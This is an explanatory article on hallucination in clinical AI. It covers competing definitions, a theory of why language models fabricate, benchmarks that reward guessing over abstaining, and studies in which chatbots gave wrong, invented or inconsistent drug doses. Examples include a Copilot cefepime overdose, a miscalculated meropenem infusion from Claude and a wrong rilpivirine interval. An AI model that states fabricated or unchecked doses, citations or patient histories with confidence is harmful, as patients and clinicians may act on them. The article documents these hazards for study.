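# Hallucination in clinical AI: fabricated drug doses, citations and patient histories as hazards to patients

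## What counts as a hallucination, and where clinical AI can produce one

A hallucination is output that an AI system presents as fact although it is false or unsupported by the source it claims to report. Large language models, which learn from large amounts of text to predict how a given text is likely to continue, can hallucinate on any subject. In medicine, the false statement may be a drug dose, a journal article that does not exist or an illness the patient never had, and a doctor, nurse or patient may act on it. Published hallucination rates for medical summaries alone range from 1.47% to 61.6%, according to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of such summaries. The range is wide partly because researchers define hallucination differently.

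### An invented example

Suppose a woman with rheumatoid arthritis tells her doctor that penicillin once made her face swell. The doctor tells her to carry on with methotrexate, 15 mg once a week. An AI scribe, which is software that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note, then produces the following. (The case is made up.)

| In the drafted note | What was true | Factual error? | Faithfulness error? |
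| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Methotrexate 15 mg daily | The doctor said weekly | Yes | Yes |
| A 2021 trial supporting the dose | No such trial exists | Yes | Yes |
| Past history: type 2 diabetes | She never had it | No | Yes |
| Takes folic acid | She does, but nobody mentioned it | No | Yes |
| Nothing about penicillin | She reported an allergy | No | No (an omission) |

A factual error conflicts with established knowledge. A pharmacist who has never met the patient can catch the methotrexate error, because people take the drug weekly for arthritis. A faithfulness error is a statement that the source, here the consultation, doesn't support. Many people with arthritis have diabetes, so a reader can catch the diabetes line only by checking the transcript or the record, or by asking the patient. The folic acid line is true and medically sensible, but it is still a faithfulness error because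 the scribe had no grounds for it. If the doctor had mistakenly said "daily", a note that repeated it would be faithful to the consultation but could still harm the patient.

The trial and the diabetes are fabrications, because the software invented them. The dose is a more ordinary error, in which the software garbled real information, as a tired person might when typing up notes. The missing allergy is an omission. Every sentence in the note could be correct without it, so to find it a reviewer has to start from the transcript and check that each detail appears in the note. If the scribe had written "dose not stated" when it had no clear dose to report, that would have been an abstention, which is usually safer.

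### Competing definitions

Researchers do not agree on which of these lines to count. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, judged AI-drafted notes against the transcript and nothing else. (All of them worked for Tortus AI, whose own product supplied the starting prompts.) Two doctors read every sentence of each note and labelled it a hallucination if the transcript held no evidence for it; a senior clinician settled disagreements. The team then sorted the hallucinations into four types:

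- fabrication, where the information appears nowhere in the transcript
- negation, where the note denies a clinically relevant fact
- causality, where the model supplies a cause that nobody stated
- contextual, where the note mixes unrelated topics

By this test the folic acid line counts, and a faithful copy of the doctor's own slip does not.

A rival definition reserves "medical hallucination" for output that is factually wrong, illogical or unsupported by authoritative evidence in a way that could alter a clinical decision. *Magnitude and Impact of Hallucinations in Tabular Synthetic Health Data* notes that an earlier wording of this definition tests content against the real world and covers biased conclusions and bad reasoning as well as false facts. Under this definition, the folic acid line probably doesn't count as a hallucination, but the daily methotrexate does, whoever made the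 error, and so does a badly argued diagnosis built from true statements.

The main question is whether potential harm belongs in the definition of a hallucination or in a separate grade. Including it in the definition keeps trivial errors out of the count, such as a note that wrongly records that the patient came by bus. But someone must then guess what a clinician would have done with each error, and people guess differently. Asgari and colleagues count first and grade afterwards, which loses less information. They judged 44% of the hallucinated sentences they found capable of affecting diagnosis or management, so a harm-based count of the same notes would have been less than half as large.

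Other studies define hallucination much more narrowly, or differently. *Can Artificial Intelligence Support Patient Education in Scabies?* counts only references that do not exist or have at least two of their title, first author and year wrong, so bad treatment advice would not affect its hallucination rate. *Application of Large Language Models in Complex Clinical Cases* counts any recommendation or rationale that conflicts with current guidelines or contradicts the case data, including defensible departures from guidelines that many doctors would call differences of opinion. *Cross-linguistic differences in responses to patient queries on osteonecrosis*, a study of questions about a bone disease of the hip, counts any assertion that a chosen set of guidelines and consensus statements contradicts or does not support. A true statement on a point those documents do not cover could therefore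 count against the model. Heydari and Alavi (2026), in *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare*, reviewed 21 sources and reported no consensus on what the term means or how to measure it. They conclude that this disagreement makes it hard to estimate how common hallucinations are or whether a remedy works.

### The dispute over the word

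Doctors have objected to the word "hallucination" from early on. In psychiatry it means a sensory experience with no outside stimulus, and Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, argue that language models have no sensory experiences. They prefer "confabulation", the psychiatric term for mistaken details that a person produces without realising they are wrong, as can happen in dementia or after a stroke. They concede that fewer people know the word. *Black Box Warning*, a paper on infectious-disease consultation, also predicts that clinicians will recognise these errors better if they are called confabulations.

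There is also a moral objection to the word "hallucination". The radiology news site AuntMinnie reported an exchange of letters in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in August 2023, in which the psychiatrist Joseph Thornton argued that the word stigmatises people who hallucinate. Teva Brender, the internist whose article had prompted Thornton's letter, agreed to stop using it but had doubts about replacing it with "confabulation". That term means producing a false memory without intending to deceive, and Brender thought that even mentioning intention suggests a mind.

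"Confabulation" has also acquired a second, technical meaning. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* restricts it to claims that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that the answer changes with irrelevant details such as the random number that starts the model's sampling. In the paper's example, a model given identical instructions is asked about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, and it sometimes answers KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D, which is wrong. The term excludes errors that a model repeats every time because it absorbed a common misconception in training. This distinction has a practical use that the psychiatric one lacks, because asking the same question several times can expose arbitrary errors but not consistent ones.

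The third candidate is "bullshit", which the philosopher Harry Frankfurt defined as speech by someone who, unlike a liar, is indifferent to the truth. Philosophers who apply the word to chatbots argue that developers build these systems to produce convincing text, so the same process produces both true and false sentences. Hallucination and confabulation, by contrast, suggest an occasional failure in a system that otherwise keeps track of the facts. If the bullshit account is right, a dose that looks normal deserves as much checking as one that looks odd.

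Springer Nature Communities' *Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit?* replies that Frankfurt's concept does not fit a system that is not an agent. In *How Not to Talk About Chatbot Mistakes*, Pantsar and Fabry (2024) reject all three words because, they argue, each borrows from human perception, thought or action and none improves our understanding of why chatbots get facts wrong. They may well be right, but "hallucination" is still in use despite the objections. Heydari and Alavi used it in November 2026, while noting that researchers dispute it.

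### Where these errors arise

When a clinician asks a model a general medical question, the model usually has no source document to work from, and its errors are mostly factual. *Black Box Warning* describes a case in which GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, was asked for a plan for a patient with HIV and cryptococcal meningitis, a fungal infection around the brain. The model recommended starting antiretroviral drugs immediately, which a randomised trial had shown increases deaths. A specialist would see the problem, but a non-specialist might well miss it because the plan was detailed and well organised.

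Patients ask chatbots similar questions but are less able to check the answers. In *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care*, Yang, Ko and Woo (2026) found 71 studies in which people graded a model's medical answers, 45 of which concerned public uses such as patient education. Those 45 studies assessed whether answers were understandable and whether they could do harm more often than the 26 clinical studies, which more often assessed agreement with guidelines.

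When AI drafts a note from a transcript, a reviewer can in principle compare the two. A record summary, an AI-written digest of a patient's existing notes, also has a source, but that source may be hundreds of pages long, and the reader wants the summary in order to avoid reading it. MDedge, a medical news outlet, reported cases of summaries that said "no known drug allergies" for patients who had allergies. Under Asgari and colleagues' scheme, this is a negation. It is arguably worse than an omission, since a summary that doesn't mention allergies might at least prompt someone to ask. One partial answer is to link each detail to its source document, as in the heart-failure summaries described in *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models*.

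Some clinicians also have models draft their replies to patients' messages. A draft can be wrong about the medicine or the patient's record, and the clinician who sends it is often the only check before the patient reads it.

Agents are models that carry out a task over several steps, using tools and their own earlier output. *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation* describes an agent system for acute stroke. In one case, hallucinated content led the system to the wrong recommendation even though it had identified the relevant details. Agents complicate the idea of faithfulness because the output of one step becomes the source for the next, so a later step can be faithful to a finding that an earlier step made up.

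### Denominators and severity grades

A hallucination rate depends on its denominator, which may be claims, sentences, references, notes, answers or patients. Suppose an auditor reads 100 notes of 30 sentences each and finds 45 false sentences. The rate per sentence is 45 in 3,000, or 1.5%, however those sentences are distributed. But the share of notes containing a false sentence is 45% if each one is in a different note, and 9% if they cluster five to a note.

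If each sentence has an independent probability *p* of being false, the share of *n*-sentence notes with at least one false sentence is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, or about 36% when *p* = 0.015 and *n* = 30. Real errors are unlikely to be independent, so the formula is only a rough guide, and applying it requires knowing how long the notes are. A product reported to hallucinate in 1.5% of sentences may therefore be as good as one reported to hallucinate in 36% of notes.

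*Voice-Based Structured Nursing Documentation Using Automatic Speech Recognition and Large Language Models* splits each nursing note into single claims and has another model, GPT-4o, check each claim against the transcript. It reports both the average share of unsupported claims and the share of notes that fall below a threshold. Under the strict threshold, a note fails if any claim is unsupported. Under the relaxed one, a note fails only if less than 95% of its claims are supported, so one unsupported claim fails a note of ten claims but not a note of twenty. The relaxed threshold seems a poor fit for medicine, because the one unsupported claim may be the dose.

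Even within one paper, error rates can have different denominators. Asgari and colleagues report that omissions (3.45%) were more common than hallucinations (1.47%), but the first figure is a share of transcript sentences and the second a share of note sentences. Because the transcripts were almost four times as long as the notes, there were about nine times as many omissions as hallucinations per note, although the omission percentage is only a little over twice the hallucination percentage.

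Severity grades are meant to separate trivial hallucinations from dangerous ones. Asgari and colleagues call an error "major" if it could change the patient's diagnosis or management when left uncorrected, and "minor" otherwise. They then grade the major hallucinations on a second scale, adapted from medical device assessment, which combines an error's likelihood with its worst consequence, on five levels from minor to catastrophic. "Major" has a different meaning on this scale, where the death of one patient is a major consequence and only harm to several patients is catastrophic. The osteonecrosis study uses four levels, from 0 to 3, and counts a response as unsafe only at level 2 or above. All these grades are reviewers' predictions of possible harm, not records of actual injuries.

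### What each kind of study can show

Hospitals would most like to know how many patients come to harm, but no single type of study can measure this. Theory can explain why errors persist, but gives no error rate for any product. Tests of models can be large and tightly controlled. *Multi model assurance analysis*, for instance, used 300 short cases, each containing one made-up test, sign or disease, and measured how often six models elaborated on it. Such a test cannot show how often real questions contain a falsehood of this kind. Audits come closer to practice, but auditors can only check a document against the sources they have, and Asgari and colleagues worked from mock consultations, so no patient's treatment depended on the notes. Experiments on clinicians measure the catch rate, which is the share of errors that a reviewer notices and corrects, and can reveal automation bias, the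 tendency to accept a machine's output against one's own better judgement. But volunteers who know they are being studied may read more carefully than they would at the end of a shift. Studies of multi-step systems can trace an error from one step to the next, but usually in simulation. Reports from practice can establish that harm has happened, but cannot give a rate, because nobody knows how many errors went unnoticed.

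The evidence is also thin for the number of papers published. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* cites a review of 30 studies of medical summarisation. Two of those studies tested their system on data from outside institutions or populations, and one analysed the risks to patients. Yang, Ko and Woo found that most grading panels had five members or fewer. *Generative large language models in the clinical management of Alzheimer's disease* covers 11 studies of dementia care. Two of them measured hallucination, and none followed a model's use with patients as it happened.

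## Why models fabricate, and why it matters more in medicine

Some researchers trace hallucinations to the statistics of training, which leaves gaps in what a model can get right, and to grading methods that reward models for filling those gaps with guesses. Others hold that current models usually contain the relevant facts but fail to put them together. Models should abstain more often if the problem is guessing, but abstention will help less if the problem is faulty reasoning, because a model may then be wrong without any sign of doubt.

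### Why generating is harder than checking

Developers build a language model in two stages. Pretraining fits it to a huge body of text, so that it gives each possible statement roughly the probability that the statement has in that text. Post-training then makes the model more useful and less prone to confident falsehoods. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, proved that pretraining leads to errors even if every training document is true. (Three of the four worked at OpenAI.)

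Their proof compares writing statements with marking them. Take all the plausible statements on a subject and divide them into a valid set *V* and an erroneous set *E*. Now set a quiz in which half the items are true statements, drawn as they occur in real text, and half are errors picked at random. Any language model can serve as a marker: count a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|, and as an error otherwise. Then

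error rate in writing ≥ 2 × (error rate in marking) − |*V*|/|*E*| − *δ*

where *δ* measures miscalibration. It is the gap between the total probability that the model gives to statements above the cutoff and the share of real text that those statements make up.

The factor of two arises because each false statement makes up 1/(2|*E*|) of the quiz, but if it passes as valid, the model generates it with a probability above the cutoff of 1/|*E*|, which is at least twice as much. The argument for true statements that fall below the cutoff also depends on calibration. A calibrated model must put as much total probability below the cutoff as real text does. Valid statements there can account for little of it, since each holds at most 1/|*E*| and there are few of them, so most of it goes to falsehoods.

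Pretraining pushes *δ* towards zero, because a model with a large *δ* could fit the text better by scaling some of its probabilities up or down. A badly calibrated model can escape the bound. For example, a model that answers "I don't know" to everything makes no errors, and neither does a program that looks up answers in a fixed list and otherwise abstains. So the theorem implies that errors are hard to avoid in a freshly pretrained model, but it doesn't imply this for a finished product.

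### Facts that appear only once

A model can learn to tell valid text from errors when the text follows a pattern, as spelling does, but not when the facts are arbitrary, as people's birthdays are. For such facts, Kalai and colleagues show that a pretrained model's hallucination rate is at least roughly the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of birthdays appear only once in the training data, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The result builds on Alan Turing's method for estimating how much a sample has missed. By the same reasoning, a birdwatcher who has seen many species only once should expect that there are many more they haven't seen.

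The usual adult dose of amoxicillin appears in thousands of documents, but the dose of a rarely used antifungal for a premature baby on dialysis might appear in a single case report. A pretrained model will still complete a sentence about the antifungal dose with a number in milligrams per kilogram, because sentences of that kind contain one.

The theorem doesn't give an error rate for such doses, however. In full, the bound is

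error rate ≥ *s* − 2/*k* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*

where *s* is the share of one-off facts, *k* the number of wrong answers available and *N* the number of training examples. A birthday has 364 wrong answers, so 2/*k* is about half a percentage point. If a dose has only ten plausible wrong values, 2/*k* is 20 points, which cancels a one-off share of 20% completely. Doses aren't arbitrary either. They vary with weight, kidney function and the doses of related drugs, so a model can often interpolate. That should make it right more often than it is with birthdays, but it also makes the wrong answers look sensible.

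Invented references pose a different problem for the theory. Other articles, web pages and CVs repeat the title of a published paper, so few titles should be one-offs, yet models are notorious for inventing references. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version published in *Nature*, and suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database. They may be right, but then the one-off rule does not explain invented references. The general bound still covers these errors, but only because it allows for almost any cause of error.

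*Innovation* (2026) points out that the earlier framework of Kalai and Vempala, on which this work builds, has no notion of truth beyond what the distribution of documents contains. Under that framework, a model that repeats a superseded dose is not hallucinating if textbooks still print it. The 2025 paper assumes that the training text is valid and treats mistakes in it as an extra source of error.

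### Grading that rewards guesses

Post-training could in principle teach a model to say when it doesn't know, but Kalai and colleagues argue that benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, discourage this. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right scores better on average than abstaining.

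Suppose instead that abstaining scores 0 and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. An answer with probability *c* of being right then has an expected score of *c* − (1 − *c*) × *t*/(1 − *t*), which is above zero exactly when *c* is greater than *t*. Say the model's best guess at the dose has a 30% chance of being right for the baby on dialysis and an 80% chance for a better-documented drug.

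| Penalty for a wrong dose | Threshold *t* | Expected score at 30% | Expected score at 80% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 0.5 | −0.4 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.75 | −1.8 | 0.2 |
| 9 | 0.9 | −6.0 | −1.0 |

The best policy is to state even the 30% dose when there is no penalty, and to withhold even the 80% dose when the penalty is 9. (The 2025 paper prints a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but the formula gives 3, as in the *Nature* version.) Real doses might call for an even stricter threshold. If a wrong dose does 99 times as much harm as a right one does good, *t* is 0.99. Kalai and colleagues accept that the right penalty varies with the setting and want it stated in each test question, a format they call an open rubric.

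Nine of the ten popular benchmarks examined gave no credit for abstaining, and the tenth gave only partial credit. This can affect how models rank. The *Nature* version reports that on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 general factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini. Yet o4-mini got more than three-quarters of the questions wrong, while GPT-5-mini often abstained and made far fewer errors.

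Kalai and colleagues then tried a simple remedy on four leading models of late 2025: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered twice and abstained if its answers disagreed. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell from 71% to 61%, but its score with a one-point penalty for errors rose from 0.43 to 0.52. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the remedy. When the question stated the scoring rule, the remedy improved every model's score. Without it, at penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero, so a program that always answered "I don't know" would have beaten them.

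The experiment is good evidence that accuracy scores hide the value of abstaining, but weaker evidence that such scores made the models overconfident, because the researchers regraded finished models without training any.

Medical benchmarks can also miss fabrications. Many use rubrics, which list what a good answer should or shouldn't contain. Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, took medical answers written by OpenAI's o3, had another model plant a single error in each, and graded both versions against the same rubric. Two clinical reviewers checked each of 117 pairs, and 80.3% of their judgements were that the error would change diagnosis or management. The rubric scores often stayed the same, in one example even when the planted error multiplied a dose by a hundred. Rubrics worked best when they named the specific fact to check and worst on additions their writers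 hadn't anticipated, and fabrications are usually additions of this kind. Since some developers also use rubric scores as a training signal, invented details may go unpenalised in training too.

### The case for failures of reasoning

*Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) provides the main medical evidence for the rival view. It tested 11 models on the seven tasks of Med-HALT, a medical hallucination benchmark. Three tasks test reasoning by asking the model to judge whether a suggested answer is correct, detect that none of the listed options is right, or detect a nonsensical question. The other four test memory by asking for the title or web link of a paper in PubMed, a database of medical literature.

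The general-purpose models gave hallucination-free answers a median of 76.6% of the time, compared with 51.3% for models built for medicine. Telling a model to reason step by step reduced hallucinations in 86.4% of comparisons. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate of hallucination-free answers, for example, rose from 87.6% to over 97%. Physicians who examined the remaining errors attributed 64–72% of them to faulty reasoning about causes or the order of events rather than missing knowledge.

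The gap between general and medical models may partly reflect differences in size and age rather than medical training. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026) suggests that broad pretraining grounds a model in facts and that narrow tuning can erode this. *MedVH*, a test of models that read medical images, also found that specialised models often hallucinate more than general ones. But some of the medical models in an earlier version of Kim and colleagues' study, such as MedAlpaca-13B, were fairly small adaptations of older systems, while the general models included OpenAI's o1-preview. *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications* offers a fairer comparison, between two models of the same size. Physicians rated 15.4% of answers from Google's small MedGemma model inaccurate, against 18.5% for the general model. So medical training can help a little, though probably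 not enough to make up for a weaker starting model.

The physicians' finding also calls for caution. In the earlier version, seven annotators with medical training judged the output of five models that had been given 20 published case reports and asked to put events in order, interpret laboratory results or suggest diagnoses. The cases contained most of the facts the models needed, so missing knowledge could have caused only some of the errors. The annotators also disagreed a lot about the type of hallucination, with agreement averaging 0.272 on a scale from 0 to 1. One annotator objected that a GPT-4o timeline left out a gastric bypass (strictly an omission), another that the same timeline ignored the timing of two earlier visits, and a third that it put examination findings at the wrong points.

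If the later audit used similar material, the 64–72% figure applies to models working from a supplied record, and would be a poor guide to what happens when a nurse asks a model for a dose without supplying any text.

### Tests on newer models

Several 2026 studies try to separate ignorance from misuse of knowledge, although none of them is medical. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) asked models to choose between two candidates, then asked separately about the fact that rules out the wrong candidate and the fact that fits the right one. A Claude model on a low setting answered both separate questions correctly for 76.34% of the items but still chose the wrong candidate in 18.99% of those, which made up 60.66% of all its errors. These figures imply a higher error rate, about 40%, when it missed at least one of the two facts. Complete ignorance, meaning both separate answers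 were wrong, accounted for at most 5.5% of its errors.

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) places the problem at recall, between storing a fact and reasoning with it. Leading models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 95–98% of the facts tested, but failed to produce 26–34% of them directly. With step-by-step thinking, the failures fell to 11–12%. Recall depended on how popular the fact was and on the direction in which the question was asked. This complicates Kim and colleagues' argument, since step-by-step prompting can raise a score by helping a model retrieve a fact, so an improvement doesn't prove that the model's logic was at fault. It also changes what the one-off rule might mean for a large model, which may have stored a rarely documented dose and still fail to recall it.

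Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle*, searched 58 sources for a trade-off between better reasoning and factual reliability, which is possible in theory, but found no matched comparison that establishes it. Progress has also been uneven. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) measured how often models invent the names of software packages, which, like references, must be exactly right. Its five models invented between 3.63% and 5.02% of the packages they mentioned, while the best model in a study of 2024 models invented 3.59%. GPT-5.4-mini had the highest rate per package mentioned but the lowest per response, because it refused 31.51% of the prompts.

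The statistical and reasoning accounts are more compatible than they first appear. The theorem about writing and marking covers any classification error, including those that arise because a model is poorly suited to the task rather than because it lacks knowledge. Kalai and colleagues give the example of counting letters. Across ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", while DeepSeek-R1, which reasons step by step, counts letters reliably. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) includes both kinds of error. It uses "confabulation", a term with several other meanings, for answers where the relevant memory is absent or out of reach, and "semantic illusion" for wrong answers to questions that the same model can answer correctly in another form.

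The remedy is still disputed. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) argues that abstention can suppress false statements but cannot correct a model's mistaken picture of the world, and that looking things up helps less when the answer has to be inferred. A model asked to recall a rare dose should, it seems, look it up or abstain. But a model that has the whole record and confuses the order of two operations needs better reasoning, or a reader who checks its output. Abstention would help there only if the model became less confident when its reasoning went wrong, and the four models' negative scores on SimpleQA suggest that confidence is not yet a reliable signal.

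### What medicine adds

These mechanisms also operate outside medicine, but several features of medical work make the resulting errors more dangerous. One is that some drugs, such as insulin, digoxin, lithium and warfarin, have a narrow margin between a useful dose and a harmful one. A small change in the text can make a dose harmful. Writing "daily" instead of "weekly" changes only one word, and moving a decimal point one place can produce a tenfold overdose, while the rest of the sentence reads as it would if the dose were right.

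Errors also differ in whether anyone can act on them. *Beyond Accuracy* (Doshi, 2026) proposes scoring answers by how much risky language they contain, such as doses, contraindications, instructions to stop a drug or advice to stay away from hospital. In a test on 200 invented patient questions, scores rose substantially when the prompt invited advice on management. The test used small, old models. The score counts phrases without checking whether the advice is correct, so it measures how much damage an error could do, not how often errors occur.

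Fabrications can persist in medical records because clinicians routinely copy parts of old notes into new ones. If an AI scribe wrongly adds diabetes to the history of a woman with arthritis and her doctor signs the note, the diagnosis can pass into a referral letter, then a hospital record, then an AI summary of that record. Each repetition looks like confirmation, and the summary would pass a faithfulness check because it matches the record.

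Patients, and clinicians outside their own field, often cannot check an answer themselves, and they cannot assume that a second model will catch the errors for them. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* cites a study, MedHalu, in which models were no better than laypeople at detecting medical hallucinations, although newer models may well do better. Kim and colleagues add that medical knowledge changes quickly, so advice that was right when the model was trained may since have become wrong.

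Checking for fabrications also takes time. If comparing a drafted note with its transcript took three minutes, a doctor who sees 25 patients a day would spend an hour and a quarter checking, which is probably more time than the software saved. A model with a consistent error can also repeat it in every hospital that uses the product, whereas a doctor's mistaken belief about a dose endangers only that doctor's patients.

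### A hazard formula

A simple product shows how these factors combine:

errors acted on = outputs × error rate × share that matters × share missed × share acted on

The values below are illustrative and are not estimates for any product. They describe a hospital group that produces 100,000 AI-drafted notes a year.

| Factor | Illustrative value | Notes remaining |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outputs | 100,000 notes | 100,000 |
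| Error rate: notes with a hallucination | 10% | 10,000 |
| Share that matters: could change care | 20% | 2,000 |
| Share missed by the reviewer | 30% | 600 |
| Share acted on | 25% | 150 |

The result is 150 notes a year in which a serious error gets past the reviewer and affects what somebody does. This isn't a count of injuries, since a patient can take a wrong dose without being harmed. The error rate must be measured per output, and for an agent it must cover the whole task, because mistakes can enter at any step. Omissions need a separate calculation that uses the share of omissions reviewers miss.

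The factors multiply, so halving any one of them halves the result, and growth in volume can cancel an improvement in the model. If the error rate falls by half while the number of notes triples, the total rises from 150 to 225.

Each share must also apply to the errors left by the line above. Published figures can mislead here because a catch rate measured on all errors, for example, may not hold for the serious ones. Suppose half of the 2,000 serious errors are conspicuous, such as a tenfold dose of a familiar drug, and half are inconspicuous, such as a plausible diagnosis the patient never had. Reviewers miss 10% of the conspicuous errors and 50% of the inconspicuous ones, which makes 600 as before. If a better model then eliminates every conspicuous error, serious errors fall by half, but reviewers still miss 500, and the number acted on falls only from 150 to 125. If the reviewers then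 grow less careful because they rarely find errors, and miss 60% of the inconspicuous ones, the number acted on returns to 150.

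## Tests of AI advice on drug doses

Antibiotic dosing in kidney failure is a hard test for a language model, because published evidence is scarce and an error in either direction can harm the patient. Failing kidneys clear many drugs slowly, so normal doses can build up to a toxic level. But some of these patients are on a machine that continuously filters their blood, which also removes the drug at a rate that depends on the machine's settings. For them, a dose reduced for kidney failure may be too small to treat the infection.

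In *User Beware*, Hambrick, Dubinsky and colleagues (2026) put three made-up cases of this kind to six AI tools between July and September 2025. The patients were a young woman who had stopped producing urine but was not on a machine, an 11-year-old boy who was on one, and a two-year-old girl whose machine was running at a very high rate. Six investigators asked every tool about every case, giving 18 answers per tool, and mostly used free versions. They had already reviewed the literature and agreed on the right answers. They also compared the tools' doses with Lexicomp, a drug reference that many hospitals use.

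| Tool | Agreement with investigators | Agreement with Lexicomp | Mean variation in daily dose on repeats | Answers admitting uncertainty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenEvidence | 94.3% | 72.3% | 50% | 9 of 18 |
| Copilot | 69.3% | 69.3% | 126% | 1 of 18 |
| Claude | 69.3% | 27.7% | 108% | 18 of 18 |
| Perplexity | 69.3% | 63.7% | 263% | 6 of 18 |
| ChatGPT | 50.0% | 41.7% | 469% | 0 of 18 |
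| Gemini | 27.9% | 5.7% | 248% | 6 of 18 |

Agreement with the investigators averaged 63%. The two agreement columns differ a good deal, most of all for Claude, whose score is more than 40 points lower when Lexicomp is the standard. Specialists disagree about these doses too, so the percentages measure closeness to one panel's opinion as much as accuracy. The scoring also treated a missing dose as a disagreement, so when Claude declined to recommend a dose, as it sometimes did, it got no more credit than for a wrong one. Kalai and colleagues describe the same grading problem in general benchmarks.

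The results on repeated questions are more worrying because they don't depend on whose answer is right. One investigator per tool asked each question three times, each in a new browser session. The gap between the lowest and highest daily dose ranged from 0 to 1000% of the lowest, and at 1000% the highest dose is eleven times the lowest. The averages are rough because one person tested each tool on three cases, but a clinician who asks once can't know which of the possible answers they got. Copilot twice recommended 4,000 to 6,000 mg of cefepime a day for a patient who was passing no urine, and too much cefepime is toxic to the nervous system.

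### A meropenem dose, step by step

In one answer about the two-year-old, Claude started well but got the dose wrong. The girl weighed 10 kg, had a body surface area of 0.3 m², and needed the antibiotic meropenem.

1. The machine's flow was 8,000 mL an hour for a standard body surface of 1.73 m². Claude scaled this to the girl: 8,000 × 0.3 ÷ 1.73 is about 1,390 mL an hour, which is correct.
2. It then took figures from a published model of how the body handles meropenem and used standard equations to estimate clearance, volume of distribution and half-life. This was sound too.
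3. It recommended 320 to 400 mg a day as a continuous infusion, without showing how it got there. That is 32 to 40 mg per kg a day, when the investigators' range was 80 to 120. The girl would have received between about a quarter and a half of the dose she needed.
4. It stated the hourly rate as 13 to 17 mg per kg. Dividing 320 and 400 by 24 does give 13 and 17, but those are milligrams per hour for the whole child. Per kilogram, the rate is 1.3 to 1.7.

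One of the errors in steps 3 and 4 would give the girl too little of the drug and the other too much, depending on which line of the answer somebody copied. A nurse who set the pump to 13 mg per kg an hour would give 3,120 mg a day, more than two and a half times the upper limit of the investigators' range.

A rough calculation suggests why the daily dose might look adequate. During a steady infusion, the blood level settles at the hourly dose divided by the clearance. The stricter target in this case was 8 mg per litre, so if the machine alone removed the drug, with a clearance of 1.39 litres an hour, about 11 mg an hour would be enough. But the girl was still passing urine, so her kidneys were also removing some of the drug, and clearance varies so much in critically ill children that a dose needs a margin. The answer doesn't show whether Claude reasoned this way.

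Hambrick and colleagues argue that such a display of equations may be more dangerous than no answer, because a hurried reader will take it as proof of care. They attribute the errors to language models predicting text instead of calculating. That explanation seems too simple, since they judged the equations appropriate in about 95% of the answers that used any. But OpenEvidence, which agreed with the investigators most often, never used such equations and cited relevant published sources every time. For these three cases, finding the right paper seems to have worked better than deriving a dose.

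A larger study of kidney dosing appears to contradict the finding on repeated questions. Bertsche (2026), in *AI Chatbot Answers for Drug Dosing Adjustments According to Renal Function*, used the medication lists of 100 real geriatric patients and collected 1,600 answers from four chatbots in October 2024. Each chatbot answered the same questions twice, eight days apart, and its overall scores did not differ significantly. However, only eight of the 21 points in the score concern whether the dose is right. The rest are for completeness, references and a suitable disclaimer, so an answer that earned no points for its dose could still score 62%. Gemini's scores for correct dose recommendations did change significantly in its English answers about patients on 10 to 14 drugs. Average scores can also stay the same while the doses recommended for individual patients change.

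The clearer result from Bertsche is that as kidney function declined, scores fell for three of the four chatbots and possible harm rose. Only eight of the patients had severely reduced function, and none had kidney failure, so the study included few patients like those in Hambrick and colleagues' cases.

### Invented, miscalculated and mismatched doses

Different mistakes can produce a wrong dose, and a check that catches one may be useless against another.

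When a model invents a dose, it produces a plausible number that has no source. *A comparative study of the performance of different large language models*, which used China's licensing examination for pharmacists, reports that several models made up dosages and drug names when the questions were obscure. Models can also invent the time to leave between two drugs. *Performance comparison of large language models for medication counseling* reports that the chatbot Doubao advised a two-hour gap when asked whether the HIV drug rilpivirine can be taken with antacids. The gap in the guidelines is four hours, and a shorter one can make rilpivirine less effective. Anyone who looks up the drug can catch this kind of error.

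A miscalculated dose results from an error in applying a genuine rule, as with the hourly rate of meropenem. Looking up the drug may not reveal the error, because the rule is correct, so someone has to redo the calculation.

A mismatched dose is correct for a different patient. The standard dose of apixaban, a drug that prevents clots, is 5 mg twice a day, but a frail 85-year-old woman with poor kidney function may need half that. If a model recommends 5 mg twice a day for her, the reference book will list that dose and the arithmetic will be correct. Only a reader who knows her age, weight and kidney function, and knows that they affect the dose, will see the problem.

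Software can remove much of the miscalculation. In MedCalc-Bench, a standard test of medical calculation, a model must work out a result such as a risk score or an adjusted dose from a patient's notes. On one public leaderboard, the best model got 34.8% right when simply asked for the answer. *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think* (2026) objects that no doctor memorises such formulas, and that the test mostly measures recall and decimal arithmetic. If so, a model with access to a calculator should do far better, and the 34.8% is a poor guide to how a well-built product would perform.

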